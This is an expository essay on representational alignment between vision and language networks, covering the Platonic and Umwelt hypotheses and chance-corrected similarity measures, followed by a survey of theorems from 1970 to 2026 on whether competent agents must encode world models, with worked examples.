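*Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems treat the same items as similar and the same items as different. Researchers compare these similarities because they can't compare two networks activation by activation. One network may have 768 activations in a layer and the other 4,096, with no correspondence between them.

The measure that Huh's group mainly used counts shared neighbours. For each item $i$, let $N_X(i)$ be the $k$ items nearest to it in one network and $N_Y(i)$ the $k$ nearest in the other. With $n$ items, the score is

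$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose a vision network receives photographs of five objects and a language network receives their captions. In this example, $k$ is 2 and each network arranges its items along a line, though real networks use thousands of dimensions.

| Item | Position, vision | Two nearest | Position, language | Two nearest | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
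| Lemon | 0 | tennis ball, orange | 0 | orange, football | 1 |
| Tennis ball | 2 | lemon, orange | 13 | racket, football | 0 |
| Orange | 5 | tennis ball, lemon | 2 | lemon, football | 1 |
| Football | 11 | orange, tennis ball | 10 | tennis ball, racket | 1 |
| Racket | 21 | football, orange | 15 | tennis ball, football | 1 |

The networks share 4 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.4, which is worse than chance. If someone shuffled the captions, each item would still have two neighbours out of only four candidates, so the average score would be $k/(n-1) = 0.5$.

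### What the networks had in common

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks by looking at which ten images each network placed nearest to each of 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested the networks on 19 classification tasks. The networks that did well on more of the tasks had more of these neighbours in common, while weak networks differed both from the strong ones and from each other.

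But many of these networks had trained on artificial images, which would make them worse at recognising photographs and also different from networks trained on photographs. The result therefore fits the Umwelt explanation too.

The comparison between vision and language is more striking because most of the networks had trained on only one of the two. Huh's group compared them using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision networks. Longer, more detailed captions also increased the overlap.

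CLIP, a vision network trained to match pictures with text, scored highest. Its alignment with language models fell when developers fine-tuned it to sort photographs into categories. This drop is expected under the task-relativity claim, since a narrower task requires less of what the network shared with text.

In the main comparison, alignment between vision and language reached only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a sign of major differences. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours per item, shuffled captions would score only about 0.01 for any one pair of layers, so 0.16 is far above chance. But it also means that, on average, about five in six of an item's neighbours differed between the vision and language models.

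### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger networks can score higher without being more alike. One affects measures that compare the whole arrangement of items rather than just each item's neighbours. On these measures, even two unrelated networks get a positive score, which grows with the ratio of activations per layer to items. The largest language model had about eight times as many activations per layer as there were pictures.

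Having more layers can also raise the reported score by chance. Researchers usually don't know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of the other, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 pairs, and the highest of 900 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 100.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They randomly reassigned captions to pictures, searched all the layers again for the best score, and repeated this many times. Let $\tau$ be the score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. An observed score $s$, on a scale with a maximum of 1, then becomes

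$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A perfect match still scores 1, and anything that shuffling could easily produce scores 0, including the 0.4 for the fruit and sports equipment.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same 1,024 pictures as Huh's group. For each measure, they calculated how closely alignment followed the language model's capability.

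| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | whole arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | whole arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours | neighbours only | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable networks are thus more alike in which items they place close together, but there is much less evidence that their whole arrangements are becoming more alike. The distances between neighbours don't match either. Gröger and colleagues call their narrower conclusion the *Aristotelian* Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two identical arrangements would also have identical neighbours. Their conclusion that global convergence "largely disappears" is slightly too strong for correlations of around 0.4, but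 the contrast with the results for neighbours is clear.

### Links without lengths

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes the link between performance and alignment as limited to the neighbour measure. However, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that such comparisons mix up two differences between the measures, either of which could explain the result. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the measures that failed the correction are global and depend on numerical quantities such as distances.

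They therefore needed a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they connected all the items with the shortest possible set of links, called a *minimum spanning tree*, then counted the links each pair of networks shared. In the five-item example, the vision tree links lemon to tennis ball, tennis ball to orange, orange to football and football to racket. The language tree links lemon to orange, orange to football, football to tennis ball and tennis ball to racket. Only the link from orange to football appears in both trees, so the overlap is one in four.

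The overlap between trees was above chance for all 204 pairs of vision and language networks, even after the correction for shuffling. Both this overlap and the number of shared neighbours generally rose with network size, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.968.

You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour if the networks disagreed about its length. If the lengths are $D_X$ and $D_Y$, each rescaled to its network's overall spread, the credit is

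$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. (This $\tau$ is unrelated to the threshold for shuffling.) If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link earns 0.91 of full credit when $\tau$ is 1, 0.39 when it is 0.1 and almost nothing when it is 0.01.

| Strictness $\tau$ | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
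| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You's group acknowledges that scores are bound to fall as the rule gets stricter. The advantage of larger networks also faded, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. The same happened with 143 pairs of video and text networks. More capable networks are increasingly similar in which items they group together, rather than in how far apart they place them.

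The evidence that this agreement is global is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its single nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. A measure based on the tree was therefore likely to follow the neighbour measure closely. You et al. also say that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

### The Umwelt explanation

None of this shows why the networks agree. Bosch and colleagues point out that the vision networks in such studies learned from photographs that people took, mostly of places where people live. Developers trained many of them to recognise categories that people named, and tested them on tasks that people care about. They also used ideas from human vision in the networks' designs. The networks may therefore have converged on something like a human Umwelt instead of reality.

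This also applies to language, since people write the captions as well as take the photographs. Huh and colleagues raise a similar worry when they note that researchers often want systems that reason and perform like people.

Bosch's group relies most on the argument that differences between systems are systematic. If every capable system is approaching the same representation, the remaining differences should look like random error. The mantis shrimp has sixteen types of photoreceptor, compared with three for colour in people, and the extra types are not errors. Differences between people can be systematic too. For example, childhood experience with Pokémon leaves adults with a brain region that responds to the characters. Many vision networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, so they might label a cat with elephant skin an elephant.

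These examples count against the idea that all differences are errors, but they hardly weaken what Huh and colleagues claim about networks with many tasks. A mantis shrimp is not a general-purpose system, and they state explicitly that special-purpose systems may find shortcuts, or even "effective representations detached from reality".

The evidence on people is also mixed. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* mathematically aligns different people's brain responses and reports that people share a visual code with very many dimensions, despite differences in their brains and experience. Bosch and colleagues warn that flexible matching methods can hide important differences, although a match that carries over to new images can't come entirely from the method.

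The two sides agree on more than their names suggest. Huh and colleagues accept that two networks can't converge if they receive fundamentally different information, and Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal. A bat's echoes, a rat's whiskers and a person's eyes provide very different signals, but all can indicate a solid object in the way. Bosch's group would attribute this to a need the three animals share, and Huh's to the object being there. Both explanations are probably true, since animals need to avoid solid objects only where such objects exist.

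Alignment alone can't show what two networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the *disjunction problem* in philosophy. A frog's cell that responds to both flies and small dark pellets could represent flies or flies-or-pellets, and its correlation with flies is consistent with either. Two networks might similarly group the same beach photographs together because of the sand, the sea or the photographers' habit of keeping the horizon level. The paper calls for an analysis based on what systems do with their representations. One way to start would be to change the systems' internal states and observe their behaviour.

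### Dimensions that many vision networks share

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked which parts of a network's representation are shared, instead of giving each pair of networks one similarity score. They broke the activations of several sets of vision networks into more than 200,000 dimensions, each a weighted sum of activations. They tested how well they could predict each dimension from the other networks' activations and, separately, from brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs.

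Chen and Bonner found that most dimensions of the networks' representations appeared in only one network, but a small number appeared in nearly all of them, and brain activity predicted these best. This held for 19 networks with different designs and for nine with the same design but different training tasks, such as naming objects or solving jigsaw puzzles. They could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions without making it much less similar to the brain.

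This is good evidence that the choice of task matters less than one might think, at least for the part of a network that resembles human vision. But all the networks had learned from photographs, and the tasks served mainly to produce generally useful features. Developers trained a network to solve jigsaw puzzles, for example, because solving them requires recognising parts of objects.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues included narrower networks in a follow-up with Bonner, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). They described each of 162 networks by 50 dimensions, based on how similarly the network treated 22,248 pictures of everyday objects, and scored each dimension from 0 to 1 by how consistently it reappeared in the other networks. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same network typically scored about 0.84.

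The most universal dimensions usually grouped pictures by what they showed, such as animals or food. People could not interpret 78% of the least universal ones. Neither a network's size nor its accuracy at classifying photographs predicted how universal its dimensions were. This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that bigger and better networks should have more in common.

Narrow training made a difference. One set of 25 networks shared a design and were trained on the same photographs, but each learned a different task, such as removing visual noise or judging depth. Groups of these networks averaged between 0.05 and 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for all 162. Object classification gave the most universal dimensions and noise removal the least. In another set, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained on varied objects scored just over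 0.10.

These results support the task-relativity claim, but "universal" here means common among these 162 networks. Most of them had learned to tell objects apart, so a network trained to judge depth was bound to look unusual. If the collection had contained 150 depth networks, the object classifiers might have looked unusual instead. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are biased towards tasks people find useful.

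### One model with many Umwelten

A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that a large enough model would include every Umwelt. It would represent the ultraviolet patterns that bees see and the magnetic field that migrating birds detect, along with everything people notice. Each animal's Umwelt would then be a small part of that representation.

Bosch and colleagues discuss this possibility in a footnote. They expect that such a model would need some way to select what is relevant at the moment, and that only parts of it would resemble any one animal. They don't find the question very useful for explaining the differences between actual species.

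A small calculation shows why they may be right about the resemblance. Suppose the model keeps the features that people use to compare flowers separate from the ultraviolet features that matter to bees. The squared distance between two flowers is then the sum

$$d^2 = d_{\text{person}}^2 + d_{\text{UV}}^2.$$

Two yellow flowers might be 1 apart on the human features and 5 apart in ultraviolet, so their distance in the combined model is $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. An orange flower might be 3 from the first yellow one on the human features but identical in ultraviolet, so its distance is 3. The combined model therefore puts the orange flower nearer to the first yellow one, while a person would judge the other yellow flower nearer, even though the model contains everything in the person's representation.

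So a model can contain many Umwelten even if none of the animals has converged on the model's representation. This makes the Platonic hypothesis harder to test, because its defenders could treat any difference between the model and an animal as something the animal is missing. A stricter version would require the model to keep one arrangement for all purposes. Physical Intelligence's networks slightly support this version, since broad pretraining made their activations for human hands and robot arms more alike.

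### An experiment that would separate them

Bosch and colleagues want researchers to compare networks trained on non-human senses such as smell and echolocation, in a wider range of environments, and for goals other than recognising objects. They don't report such an experiment.

A more revealing test would give networks the same information but different goals. Changing only their senses would not distinguish the hypotheses, since both allow networks to differ when only one receives ultraviolet light. Researchers could film meadows in ultraviolet and visible light, then train two families of networks on the same films. One family would learn tasks that matter to people, such as naming plants and judging whether a path is walkable, and the other would learn tasks that matter to bees, such as finding nectar and steering between stems.

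Each family would need networks of several sizes, trained on one to a hundred tasks, with several copies of each trained from different random starts. Researchers could then measure alignment on new films and correct for chance by shuffling. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, the two families should grow more alike as the networks get larger and learn more tasks, even if no task appears in both lists. Under the Umwelt hypothesis, alignment should depend on how much the two lists overlap. A large bee network with a hundred tasks would still resemble other bee networks more than human ones, and the same differences would appear in every copy.

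The 25 networks trained on the same photographs come closest to this design, but each had only one task, so the Platonic hypothesis doesn't predict that they would converge. Mathematicians have proved that agents converge on the distinctions that matter for their decisions if they store no more than they need. Trained networks usually store more, and the extra information could make networks with the same tasks look different or networks with different tasks look alike. The experimenters would therefore also have to change the networks' internal states to find out whether the features the two families share affect either family's behavior.

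## What a competent agent must represent: theorems from 1970 to 2026

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The title became a slogan. If the slogan were true, every competent controller would need a model. Experiments on trained networks cannot establish such a general claim.

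### What the good regulator theorem proves

A regulator, in this theorem, observes the state of a system and picks an action, and the state and action together produce an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the outcome's *entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

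Imagine a device that can open or shut the door of a wine cellar, depending on the weather. The cellar stays at 12°C in any weather when the door is shut, but its temperature varies when the door is open. The device does best by keeping the door shut all year.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains why the theorem proves less than its slogan suggests. Under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that a good regulator's policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted such a policy as a model because it assigns an action to every state. But the cellar device assigns the same action to every state, so its policy carries no information about the weather.

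In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the *internal model principle*, a firmer result about a narrower class of machines: linear control systems, whose response is proportional to whatever pushes them. A controller that cancels a disturbance completely, and keeps doing so when the machine's other properties change slightly, must contain something that can generate the same kind of disturbance. For example, a ship's stabiliser that cancels a swell with a ten-second rhythm needs a part that oscillates every ten seconds, but it doesn't need a model of the sea. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, counts this among the results that apply only to specialised tasks or perfect performance.

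In decision theory, Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts *as if* they had beliefs about the world and were maximising their expected benefit. But those beliefs may be false, and Richens and colleagues point out that it may even be possible to fit beliefs and preferences to an agent that acts at random. So a theorem about what an agent must know has to connect its behaviour to the actual world.

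### Adapting to a changed environment

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent must have learned an approximate *causal* model if it can do nearly as well as possible after each of a wide range of changes to its environment, given that it knows which change has taken place. Such a model represents what causes what as well as what usually occurs together.

Suppose a warning light and an alarm in a factory always come on at the same moment. A robot can plan for any goal in this factory if it knows how likely the pair is to come on next, even if it doesn't know whether the light triggers the alarm or the alarm triggers the light. But if somebody unscrews the bulb, a robot that relies on the alarm needs to know which triggers which, because the alarm will stay silent if the light triggers it. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly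 more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

They also see a risk of circular reasoning in causal interventions on networks. A researcher who changes a network's record of the world and looks for sensible new behaviour is testing whether the network copes with changed worlds. By the 2024 theorem, a network that copes well enough must already have a causal model. But the reasoning would be circular only if researchers assumed that the network would cope. The experimenters who changed Othello-GPT's internal record of the discs measured whether it coped, and it could have failed.

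### Goals that make an agent reveal probabilities

The 2025 theorem keeps the environment the same and varies the goals. It assumes the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one in full.
- The current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, and these probabilities never change.
- The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. A robot that can smash a vase for good violates this.
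- The agent's policy is deterministic and depends on the goal it is given.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and its *depth* is the number of simple goals in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

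Regret here measures how far an agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. If the best possible policy achieves a goal with probability $P^*$, an agent with failure rate $\delta$ achieves it with probability at least

$$(1-\delta)\,P^*.$$

If the best policy would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time. An agent with a failure rate of zero can still fail often on a task where even the best policy often fails.

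The theorem's central idea is to give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways, where a probability determines which way is likelier to succeed. Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, and the robot must push it ten times, shutting it again whenever it opens. Its goal is *either* to turn left first and then have the door open at most $k$ times, *or* to turn right first and then have it open more than $k$ times. The robot can't change the door's chance of opening, so it can only choose the likelier alternative with its first turn.

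| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

An observer who doesn't know how often the door opens can set this goal for every $k$ from 0 to 10 and watch which way the robot turns first. The robot switches from right to left at $k = 7$, and dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7. The estimate is rough, because a door that opened 74% of the time would also make the robot switch at 7, but using more pushes would make it more precise.

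A less competent robot gives a less exact answer. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could turn either way when $k$ is 6 or 7, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. It would still have to turn right at 5 and left at 8, since the wrong turn there would reduce its chance of success too much.

The same procedure works for any state, action and next state, so an observer can reconstruct all the transition probabilities from the robot's choices alone. Together, these probabilities form a world model in the strong sense.

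### How accurate the model must be

Let $p$ be the true probability of a transition and $\hat p$ the estimate. If the agent has failure rate $\delta$ on goals up to depth $n$, then

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are as follows:

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
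| 50 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The figures for a depth of 2 are useless, since guessing 0.5 for every probability is never off by more than 0.5. Each attempt at a transition adds two to the depth, so depths of 50 and 500 allow about 24 and 249 pushes at the door. Depth matters so much that an agent that falls 90% short of the best possible performance on goals of depth 500 must still encode fairly accurate probabilities.

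Rare events are an exception. For a probability of 0.01, with a depth of 500 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0066. This is small in absolute terms, but it means the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.017. A very competent agent can therefore still badly misjudge how often rare events happen.

Richens and colleagues state the theorem for an agent that can handle every goal up to a certain depth, which no real agent could do. But the proof needs far fewer goals, because recovering one probability takes only one either-or goal for each value of $k$.

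### An experiment with twenty states

To test the method on imperfect agents, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action could lead to only a few states. They trained agents on recordings of random behaviour in this environment. Longer recordings produced agents that could handle deeper goals. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with new recordings of the same length.

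Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which an agent's *average* shortfall stayed within 4%.

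This is encouraging evidence that the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, but the environment was tiny. An observer has to ask about every combination of state, action and next state. There are 2,000 combinations with 20 states and five actions, and there would be ten trillion with a million states and ten actions.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The error bound becomes useless for goals of depth 1. This could mean that short-sighted agents don't need a world model, or only that the proof is too weak to cover them. Richens and colleagues settled the question with a companion theorem about agents whose goals must come true in the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy implies nothing about any transition probability except that it lies between 0 and 1.

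Suppose an agent wants to leave a room in one step and always tries the left door rather than the right. Whether the left and right doors open 99% and 1% of the time or 51% and 50%, the agent only has to know which one is better. This resembles state abstractions that keep the best action and discard how good it is.

Short-sightedness here refers to how far ahead the goals reach, whereas in the orbit experiments it refers to how much of the past a system receives.

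The companion theorem also helps explain why the good regulator theorem is weak. Nayebi notes that a constant policy, like the cellar device's, can be enough for immediate control but fails when a task requires coordinating several steps.

### Random choices and hidden states

Randomness can sometimes replace understanding, so an agent that acts partly at random might seem able to avoid learning about its world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. A fast test that makes random choices relies on long-known facts, while an efficient test without randomness needed deeper mathematics.

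Cifuentes proved that random agents must also encode a world model if their failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because, on either-or goals, an agent that tosses a coin to choose its first turn succeeds half the time. That is at least half as often as the best policy, so its failure rate is at most 0.5 even though it knows nothing about the door.

Below that limit, the guarantee is somewhat weaker than for deterministic agents. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 250 attempts, the largest possible error is about 0.046 instead of 0.033.

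The result also holds when the agent can't see the full state, even when every state looks the same to it. Such an agent can't tell whether it is standing at the door, but it can choose its first turn and then wander at random. Since there is no time limit, it will eventually push the door ten times, though it never finds out whether it succeeded. To choose the right first turn, it still has to know how likely the door is to open.

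Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true states, an agent that always observes the same thing wouldn't need to know the underlying world. The result might also be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long. So the theorem doesn't show that ordinary tasks require a nearly blind agent to represent what it can't see.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. Written out in full, "at most 6 openings in ten pushes" is a list of 848 different sequences of successes and failures, but two sequences are enough. Suppose the door opens 30% of the time, and the goal is for it either to open on the first push or to stay shut for the first $s$ pushes. The chance of staying shut is 34% for three pushes and 24% for four, so an optimal agent bets on the door staying shut when $s$ is 3 and on its opening when $s$ is 4. Those two choices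 alone are enough to infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

### Average regret and untested distinctions

Nayebi replaced the worst-case failure rate with an average, which is closer to how people evaluate real systems. An either-or goal works like a bet. If the better alternative has probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the agent chooses the worse one with probability $w$, its regret is

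$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

When two outcomes have chances of 62% and 38%, an agent that chooses the less likely one a tenth of the time does about 4% worse than an agent that always chooses the likelier one. When the chances are 51% and 49%, an agent can choose the less likely outcome every time and still do only about 4% worse. We can therefore infer from low regret what an agent encodes about large differences in probability, but very little about small ones.

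Averaging makes the assumption more realistic but weakens the conclusion. With a worst-case limit on regret, the error in the recovered probabilities goes to zero as the goals get deeper. With an average, Nayebi's bound on the average error never falls below the average regret, because the agent may do very badly on some of the goals. With 20 possible next states, the average transition probability is 0.05, so an observer who guessed zero for every transition would have an average error of 0.05. That is better than the theorem guarantees for an agent with an average regret of 0.1.

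Nayebi's results on memory are more useful for agents that can't see everything. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner patrols two corridors that look identical. In one of them, driving forward leads to the charging dock 90% of the time, and in the other 10%. If its memory is the same in both, it has to make the same bet in both. It will then win half its bets on average if it visits them equally often, whereas a robot that could tell them apart would win 90%. Its regret is

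$$1 - \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.44.$$

Any robot with much lower regret must remember something that distinguishes the corridors. This result is stronger than the older one, which showed that an agent *can* act optimally by tracking the probabilities of hidden states.

What the robot must remember depends on which bets it faces. If driving forward leads to the dock 60% of the time in one corridor and 90% in the other, a simple bet on reaching the dock has the same best answer in both, so even an optimal robot could treat the corridors as the same. A test that reveals the difference has to offer an alternative with known odds, such as a lottery that pays out 75% of the time. The robot should then take the lottery in the first corridor and bet on the dock in the second. Nayebi remarks that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

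An agent can correctly predict how often each of its actions will produce each result and still not know what would have happened if it had acted differently. It may know that a door opens on 70% of pushes and 30% of pulls, but these rates don't determine whether pulling would have worked on an occasion when pushing failed. To answer that, the agent would need to know what makes the door stick.

Nayebi also proved that if two agents have regret close to zero on the same tests, and neither remembers more than clear bets require, they must sort situations into the same groups, though they may label the groups differently. Nayebi relates this convergence to the Platonic hypothesis, but it fits the Umwelt hypothesis at least as well, because the agents agree only on what their shared tests cover.

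### Remembering which world this is

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, studied agents that have to work in several environments without being told which one they are in. Two environments count as interchangeable if the same actions are good in both for every relevant goal, however much they differ otherwise. If a place looks the same in two environments but calls for different actions, an agent that can't tell the environments apart there will choose the wrong action at least half the time in one of them. An agent that loses less than those errors would make it lose must have a memory that separates the two environments.

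The researchers illustrated this with ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm it has to reach. In half of the test episodes the "up" and "down" commands are swapped. Nothing in the corridor shows whether they are, so an agent can find out only by stepping into an arm and seeing which way it went.

The researchers trained each type of agent eight times, for 5,000 episodes each.

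| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 0.88 |
| Recurrent network, remembers positions | 0.75 |
| Recurrent network, remembers positions and actions | 0.78 |
| No memory, told which world it is in | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, told which world it is in | 0.78 |

When an agent first reached the fork, a probe of its activations did no better than chance at identifying which world the agent was in. After the agent had tried an arm and come back, the probe was right 97% to 100% of the time for agents with memory but still only 50% of the time for those without.

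The probe results fit the theorem well, but the success rates also reflect how hard the agents were to train. Choosing at random at the fork would succeed half the time, but the agent without memory did much worse because it often dithered there or went back down the corridor. The recurrent network scored only 0.78 even when its input specified which world it was in, so missing information can't explain those errors.

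Yamin and colleagues also proved that a local model of how actions change the world can be recovered from certain memories. The memory must contain enough to predict how well each action would do on a set of probe goals about what happens at the next step. This condition is close to assuming the conclusion, since such a memory already predicts the next step. In ForkWorld, a network trained to predict the next position from the agents' memory did make fewer mistakes at the fork than always guessing the most common outcome. The network's error rate was 17% for the recurrent agent that remembered only positions, compared with 46% for guessing.

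### Partial models and affordances

A robot can close its gripper anywhere, but this picks up a block only if the block is within reach. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) formalize this difference in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. An *intent* is what should happen when the robot takes an action, expressed as probabilities over possible courses of events. A state and an action form an affordance if the intended probabilities are close enough to the real ones.

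They then adapt the 2025 theorem to agents that are reliable on most tasks made up of afforded actions. Such an agent must encode a partial world model, which covers those actions and may leave out the rest. This is perhaps the most natural form of the task-relativity claim for a system with a body, because what the body can do limits what the agent needs to know. Gibson, by contrast, thought that animals perceive affordances without any internal representation.

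Leaving out some actions can make planning much easier. If a task takes five actions in the right order and a robot chooses among 20 each time, there are 3.2 million sequences to search. If only four actions are worth considering, there are 1,024. But if the four leave out an action the task requires, the search will never succeed. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore suggest giving the other actions a small probability.

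They tested this by having a language model plan how a simulated robot arm could gather blocks together. In the partial version, the model first listed which actions were possible and considered only those. With three blocks, the partial version finished in five steps on average, while the full version never finished within the ten-step limit. The partial version also did better with five and seven blocks, but the researchers ran each comparison only four times. The experiment shows that a partial model can be useful for planning, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the researchers built the partial model through their prompts instead of recovering it from a competent agent's choices.

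### Narrow goals and broad goals

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model. They conclude that an agent can't become general without learning a world model. Sensing the world again doesn't get around this, because the robot has to choose its first turn before it pushes the door, and it can't tell by looking at a door how likely the door is to open.

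A defender of Brooks can cite the same paper. A robot that only has to avoid the nearest obstacle has immediate goals, so by the companion theorem it can do without transition probabilities. Under Nayebi's results, a vacuum cleaner can similarly ignore the colour of the flowers if none of its tasks depends on it. An agent can therefore leave things out of its representation when its goals are narrow, but not when they are sufficiently broad and deep.

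How broad a set of goals is also depends on which states the theorist has listed, so an agent that can handle every goal is general only with respect to that list. If the list records only the robot's position, the agent can manage with a model of how positions change. Adding the flowers to the list creates goals that involve moving them, and the agent then needs to know how to do that too.

It is less clear how often ordinary tasks are broad enough. Nobody asks a real robot to bet on whether a door will open at most six times in ten, but real tasks do contain either-or choices, such as whether to repair a machine or fetch an engineer. Each choice reveals which option the robot treats as more likely to work, and many of them would narrow down the probabilities it acts on. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also force an agent to learn a world model, but leave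 finding them to future work.

### What a policy contains

Suppose the door robot is just a table with eleven rows, one for each value of $k$. Rows 0 to 6 contain "right" and rows 7 to 10 contain "left". The robot looks up its goal and turns accordingly. It passes every test, and an observer can recover 0.7 from the table, but the robot never stores that number or calculates with it.

The information in the table affects what the robot does, unlike the unused traces that a probe can find. But the robot uses only one row at a time, and the information about the door is spread over all of them. The robot couldn't say how many pushes it takes on average to open the door, though an observer who had read the table could. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense.

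A table of choices for every goal in even a modest world would be enormous, so a real agent that passed such tests would very probably work out its choices from something more compact. This is a good reason to expect the agent to use an internal model, but it depends on practical size limits that aren't part of the theorem. Testing for such a model still requires examining and changing the agent's internals.

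The method can also miss things an agent knows. An agent with an excellent model but poor planning will make bad choices, and an observer will recover inaccurate probabilities from them. If the agent plans well from false beliefs, the method recovers those beliefs. A robot that wrongly thinks the door opens 40% of the time would switch from right to left at 4.

None of the theorems depends on how an agent became competent. Richens and colleagues write that a general agent must have *learned* a world model, but their proof applies equally to a robot that practised for years and to one whose programmer typed in every choice. Their agents learned from recordings of random behaviour. The theorems therefore give no support to the practice-first claim, though they support the task-relativity claim in one form and limit it in another. In ForkWorld, an agent has to try an arm to find out which world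 it is in only if it hasn't been told. The agent that was told succeeded every time without memory or any need to try an arm first.
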